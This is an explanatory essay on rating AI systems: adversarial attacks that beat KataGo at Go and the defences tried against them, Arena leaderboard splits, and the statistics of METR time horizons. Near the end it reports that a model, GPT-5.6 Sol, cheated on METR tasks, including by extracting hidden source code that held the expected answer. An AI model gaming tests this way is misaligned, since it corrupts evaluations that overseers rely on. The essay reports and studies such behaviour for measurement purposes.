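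People can use the trick too. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert among the researchers won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The bot's one blind spot outweighed this material advantage, although extra material could make up for a difference in skill in the chess experiments.

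### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new version had beaten the original adversary in all 50 test games. After further training against the new versions, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three stronger defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions, including new ones that Go players had found online. In the second, the defender trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the defender, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mainly processes neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which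 can relate distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
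| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, still more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Several adversaries produced these results, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The May 2024 network was stronger on average than the December 2023 one, but its greater strength did not protect it.

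The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the arms-race defender 81% of the time at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. The defender lost only a few per cent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks for the defender to learn from took a lot. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

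Most of the successful attacks involved a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings vary in countless ways, including size, the strength of the group inside and the number of escape routes. They rarely appear when the program plays against itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. On this account, a program can be very accurate in positions that strong players reach and still misjudge simple positions that they avoid. One adversary instead induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

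These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and provide little evidence about the Go programs of 2026. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in an official match, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months, but he also started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones.

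Two wins in three games are compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere between 9% and 99%, so we can't tell from the match how much the preparation helped. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. In the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory and avoided aggressive fighting. He thought KataGo's weakness was that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Chess players made the same complaint about Stockfish in odds games.

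### Leaderboards that average over languages and tasks

Ratings of language models average over users and tasks as well as opponents. Moondra and colleagues, who studied votes from Arena, found that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that each was matched by another voter's opposite vote on the same pair of models. The same share would cancel out if everyone had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model in each pair, so the figure alone doesn't show that different groups want different things.

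Splitting the votes by language gives better evidence. Rankings fitted to one language or language family separated the models much more sharply than the global ranking did, while rankings fitted to random groups of votes did not. Grok-4, one of the global top five, ranked last of 52 models among voters who used Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The size of these differences is uncertain, because in a small group a model may win or lose every vote, and its best-fitting score then has no limit.

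Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together "cover" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives a high enough probability to the actual winner. This comparison favours sets of rankings, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five covers it. A ranking and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote between clearly separated models, but they wouldn't help predict any of those votes. So the 96% figure shows that voters' preferences vary, but not that we could predict a new vote with anything like 96% accuracy.

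Pooling groups with different preferences can create a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every voter has a consistent order, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

When Moondra and colleagues split the votes by task alone, the resulting rankings described the votes about as poorly as the global one. But Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found lasting differences between tasks. They followed Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They took each developer's best model and subtracted its overall strength and the category's average level from its rating, leaving the part specific to that developer and category.

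Most of these leftovers fluctuated around zero, but 29 of 104 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. If each quarter were a separate coin toss, we would expect fewer than one such streak, though the quarters aren't fully independent because a model can remain its developer's best for some time. In every quarter, for example, Cohere's models were relatively strong in creative writing and Anthropic's were relatively weak in the English category. Models from Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics.

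Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's overall advantage shrank by 53% over the tenth-ranked model and by 66% over the fiftieth. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with about 5 more points of improvement at the next release.

A model's strengths in particular tasks matter more when the overall ratings are close. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points overall, and so has a 53% chance of winning a typical vote. If the second model has a relative advantage of 60 points in coding, it leads by 40 points there and wins 56% of coding votes. With an overall gap of 300 points, the same advantage would leave the first model a clear favourite at coding too. Someone choosing a model for a particular job should therefore look at the category rating, especially when overall ratings are similar.

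### Ordinary opponents and prepared ones

An average rating predicts a match well when the opponent is similar to the opponents the rating is based on, in style as well as strength, and neither side has prepared specially for the other. Most rated chess games roughly meet these conditions. The overall error in the AlphaGo data was also modest, apart from one trio of programs.

Preparation changes the odds most when an opponent can practise against an exact copy of a target that stays the same, as the adversary could with KataGo in these experiments. Against strong Go programs it hadn't trained on, the adversary won only 6.1% of games (Leela Zero) and 3.5% (ELF OpenGo). Those rates are still remarkable for a beginner, but far below the 97% it reached against KataGo. Keeping copies of a system private may therefore help, though not reliably, since the human expert learned the trick from game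 records and then beat Leela Zero with it. A defender that can change its play between games is also much harder to exploit. KataGo's developer neutralised the original adversary within months, and the attackers then needed substantial further training.

A long and excellent record is weak evidence that a program can withstand such an attack. Suppose a program loses one game in a thousand to ordinary opponents, and prepared adversaries who beat it 97% of the time account for 1% of its games. It then loses about 1.1% of its games overall. That average still looks superb, and the losses look like the small share any strong player would lose to chance, even though the program loses almost every game against those adversaries.

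The adversary plays Go like a beginner, but skilled researchers built it, with access to their target and more than 2,000 days of processor time. Their ability to find and exploit weaknesses decided the games, and Go ratings don't measure that ability. The games therefore don't show that weak agents can easily defeat strong ones. In an open-ended conflict, the more capable side might also be better at this kind of preparation, and a rating based on ordinary contests would then understate its advantage.

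## Fitting success curves to AI test results

Forecasters cannot watch future AI systems compete, so some use today's test results. They treat each test task as an opponent, as Rasch did with exam questions, and use the time a skilled person needs for the task as its difficulty score. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to this human time. The curve gives the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself is usually much faster.

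### The fit for one model

METR's curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ratio form of a contest success function, with h as the model's strength, t as the task's strength, and β as the decisiveness.

METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite have no usable measurement, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. Each AI model attempts every task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely,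 giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper of March 2025, makes a convenient example. Jacob Hilton lists its fitted values in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. The natural logarithm of its odds of success is

4.13 − 0.70 × log₂(t)

with t in minutes. For a one-minute task the odds are about 62 to 1. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts 0.70, which halves the odds. After 5.9 doublings, at 60 minutes, the odds are even, so this is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the model has two doublings earlier, at 15 minutes.

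The smooth curve hides uneven results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded in nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, compared with the curve's 33% to 50%. It never succeeded at tasks of two to four hours, compared with the curve's 20% to 33%. The suite then had only six tasks of that length, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in one subject could have shortened the horizon.

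METR calculates an interval for the horizon by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the ends of that interval are 420 Elo points apart. One of the main authors of METR's original paper wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

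### Chains of steps and hardest steps

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains the falling curve by treating a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its chance of completing the whole task is

p = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, then one with a one-hour horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, has an 89% chance of completing each ten-minute step (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). The horizon works like a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

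Hilton starts from the hardest step instead. Suppose the model gets m random draws and the task gets n, and the model succeeds if it has the largest number. Its chance of success is m/(m + n), by the same argument as for firms in a research tournament. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its length, this is METR's curve with β equal to 1, and the horizon is a Bradley-Terry strength. Doubling a model's strength would double its horizon and give it odds of 2 to 1 against its earlier version, a lead of about 120 Elo points.

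Both accounts can match any 50% horizon, but they predict different results for shorter and longer tasks. On Ord's account, the horizon for a success rate q is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(q)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32 for 80% and 1/69 for 99%. On Hilton's, the multiplier is (1 − q)/q, which is 1/4 for 80% and 1/99 for 99%. The table applies both to a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The last column uses a slope of about 0.6, calculated from METR's 80% horizon for the same model.

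| | Constant hazard (Ord) | Hardest step (Hilton) | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 52 minutes | 3 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Success on a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 9% | 20% |

In all three columns, the model's chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. But at ten times the 50% horizon, that chance varies by a factor of 200 across the columns. Someone who knows only a model's 50% horizon therefore knows little about how often it would succeed at much longer projects.

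METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This fits Hilton's predicted ratio of four better than Ord's of about three, although the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about ten. Hilton's account also predicts a slope of 1 for every model. He lists fitted slopes for 14 AI models, which range from 0.71 to 1.13, with most a little below 1. He suggests that errors in the human times flatten the curve.

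Ord replied to Hilton that he likes the Bradley-Terry model but finds it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. He would rather model the agent as facing a series of challenges of varying difficulty. Hilton grants that neither account is complete. Ord's leaves out that agents can recover from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out that they can fail at an easier step.

The 99% row of the table is guesswork for any model. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors in the test made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

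### Whether agents become safer from failure as they go on

In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption that an agent's chance of failure stays constant throughout a task. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that sets how the chance of failing in the next minute changes as the task proceeds. At k = 1 the chance stays constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. If agents that get through the early steps are less likely to fail later, agents should do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones.

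The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, but Ord gives an example in which its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that the 99% horizon is very uncertain.

A declining curve can also arise when the chance of failure is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks, nearly all of them the easier kind. A single constant hazard would predict 22% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 44%, because it still has a good chance on the easier ones. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, although its chance of failure doesn't fall during any single task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

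Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve alone cannot rule out that the hazard, the chance of failure at each moment, rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help test for this. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at an hour-long task as once at a two-hour task. If two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one at the longer task, the hazard is rising.

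Zhao applied this test to METR's data, with AI assistants doing much of the derivation and drafting. In an earlier release of the data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In a later release, the results for nine of ten leading models did too, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, the data would look the same. The evidence removes the main reason for believing that the hazard falls, but it doesn't establish that the hazard rises.

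Repeated attempts also help show how much of an agent's failure is luck. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A 50% success rate therefore comes partly from a mix of tasks the model can nearly always do and tasks it can hardly ever do. Ten more attempts at a task the model has failed help much less than they would if each were an independent coin toss.

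### How far modelling choices move a horizon

In a March 2026 note, METR described its method after correcting a mistake. Its fitting program had penalized steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve too flat. A very capable model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves that point further out. METR reported that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more.

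The remaining difficulty is that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the model manages only 90%, the fit improves when the curve becomes flatter everywhere. That raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The same distortion appeared in the records of mouse hierarchies when Jerdee and Newman left out luck. METR tried these alternatives:

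- a logistic curve with one slope for all models;
- a logistic curve that never exceeds 99.5%, which gives the task a luck floor;
- a version of the capped curve that lets a model's true chance vary between tasks of the same length;
- a Cauchy curve and a Weibull curve;
- logistic and Cauchy curves fitted by least squares, so that surprising failures count for less;
- four methods that assume no particular formula, including a rolling average.

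For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and those for most other models varied less. The table gives approximate results for Opus 4.6, some calculated from METR's percentages, and also covers changes to the data.

| Method or data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
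|---|---|---|
| Corrected METR fit | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | over 120 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | 51 minutes |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |

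In the fifth row, better results on short tasks reduce the 50% horizon by a quarter, because the fitted curve can then be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. This test substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the suite's 30-hour limit on task length.

Leaving out published tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a few published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on them.

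The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that four fifths of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Capping task times at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and older models' by less. The last row of the table comes from a more elaborate adjustment, which adds simulated noise to the times and extrapolates back to zero noise. It had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. METR considers this adjustment very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for leading models.

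When METR tested the curves on task families it had left out of the fit, the logistic curve with a common slope predicted best, but the Weibull, the other logistic fits and one of the methods without a formula did about as well. As with sports results, the data don't strongly favour any one link function. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR explained in its January note that the curve's two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so an AI model can improve at long tasks and get a shorter 80% horizon. For example, if its 50% horizon rises from four hours to six while the slope falls from 1 to 0.7, its 80% horizon drops from 60 minutes to 50, even if it has become no worse at short tasks. Zhao notes that the 80% horizon also changes by about a factor of ten under a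 statistical model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time is the right scale for difficulty. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

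### Rival growth paths

Horizons on METR's chart have grown exponentially. A METR employee, replying to *How to game the METR plot*, explained that this doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. A commenter on the same post noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 has roughly twice the horizon. Whether five percentage points or a doubling better describes the improvement is the same kind of dispute as the one over chess ratings.

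Steady doubling, two kinds of accelerating growth and growth that levels off all fit the horizons about equally well, so the data cannot show which path growth will follow. The forecasts from these curves diverge widely. METR's January note gives an example from the forecasting group AI Futures. Changing the assumption about how quickly each successive doubling gets easier moves the group's date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

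*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new version of METR's time horizon chart, released in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Results are weaker where success is a matter of judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

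Horizons also vary between fields. In a January note, METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the same model's rating would differ by 640 to 800 Elo points between the two fields. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related argument about ordinary work, reporting that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

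### A scoring rule that matters more than the curve

Deciding what counts as success can affect the results more than all of these statistical choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR usually counts such attempts as failures. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules.

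| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the choice of curve changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5. The middle estimate has a wide interval because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

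How to score a test result that an AI got by cheating depends on the contest being forecast. An employer who wants a working program gains nothing from a stolen answer, but in a conflict without a referee, the ability to get around the test may be what matters.

### From test scores to a head-to-head contest

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score per AI model. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, a family of methods that includes Rasch's model. These methods estimate each AI model's ability and each test item's difficulty at the same time. An AI model earns a high score by doing well on items that other models often get wrong. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link them through shared tests, just as chess ratings compare players who have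 never played each other.

Unlike METR, Epoch doesn't tie its scale to human time, so it can include tests for which nobody has timed people. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this makes the score harder to interpret. A 10-point lead means a model does better overall on the mix of tests in the index, but it doesn't show how much better without the slope of the fitted curve, because the size of a point is a convention. A 10-point Elo lead, by contrast, always means an expected score of 51.4%.

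Suppose, for illustration, that 10 index points triple the odds of answering a question correctly. Where the weaker model answers half the questions correctly, the stronger one answers 75%. If their errors are independent, only the stronger model is right on 37.5% of questions and only the weaker one on 12.5%, and they tie on the rest. On easier questions, where the weaker model answers 90% correctly, they tie 87% of the time. In both cases the stronger model wins three quarters of the questions that only one model gets right, so a gap in test ability translates into a kind of Bradley-Terry contest. The conversion fails if the slope differs from one test to another, because the same 10 points would multiply the odds by a different factor on each.

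The same reasoning applies to time horizons. If the leading model's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. If the odds of success also halve with each doubling of task length, this tenfold growth is a gain of 400 Elo points. The newer of two leading models a year apart would then complete ten out of every eleven tasks that only one of them completes.

In this contest, the models complete the same tasks separately and can't interfere with each other. In a direct contest, an agent could study its opponent, as the adversary that beat KataGo did, or choose when to attack. An overall score also doesn't show which model is better at a particular task, since rankings can differ between tasks. To turn a 10-point lead on the index into a chance of winning a cyberattack or a commercial race, a forecaster would need results from contests of that kind between models with known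 scores.
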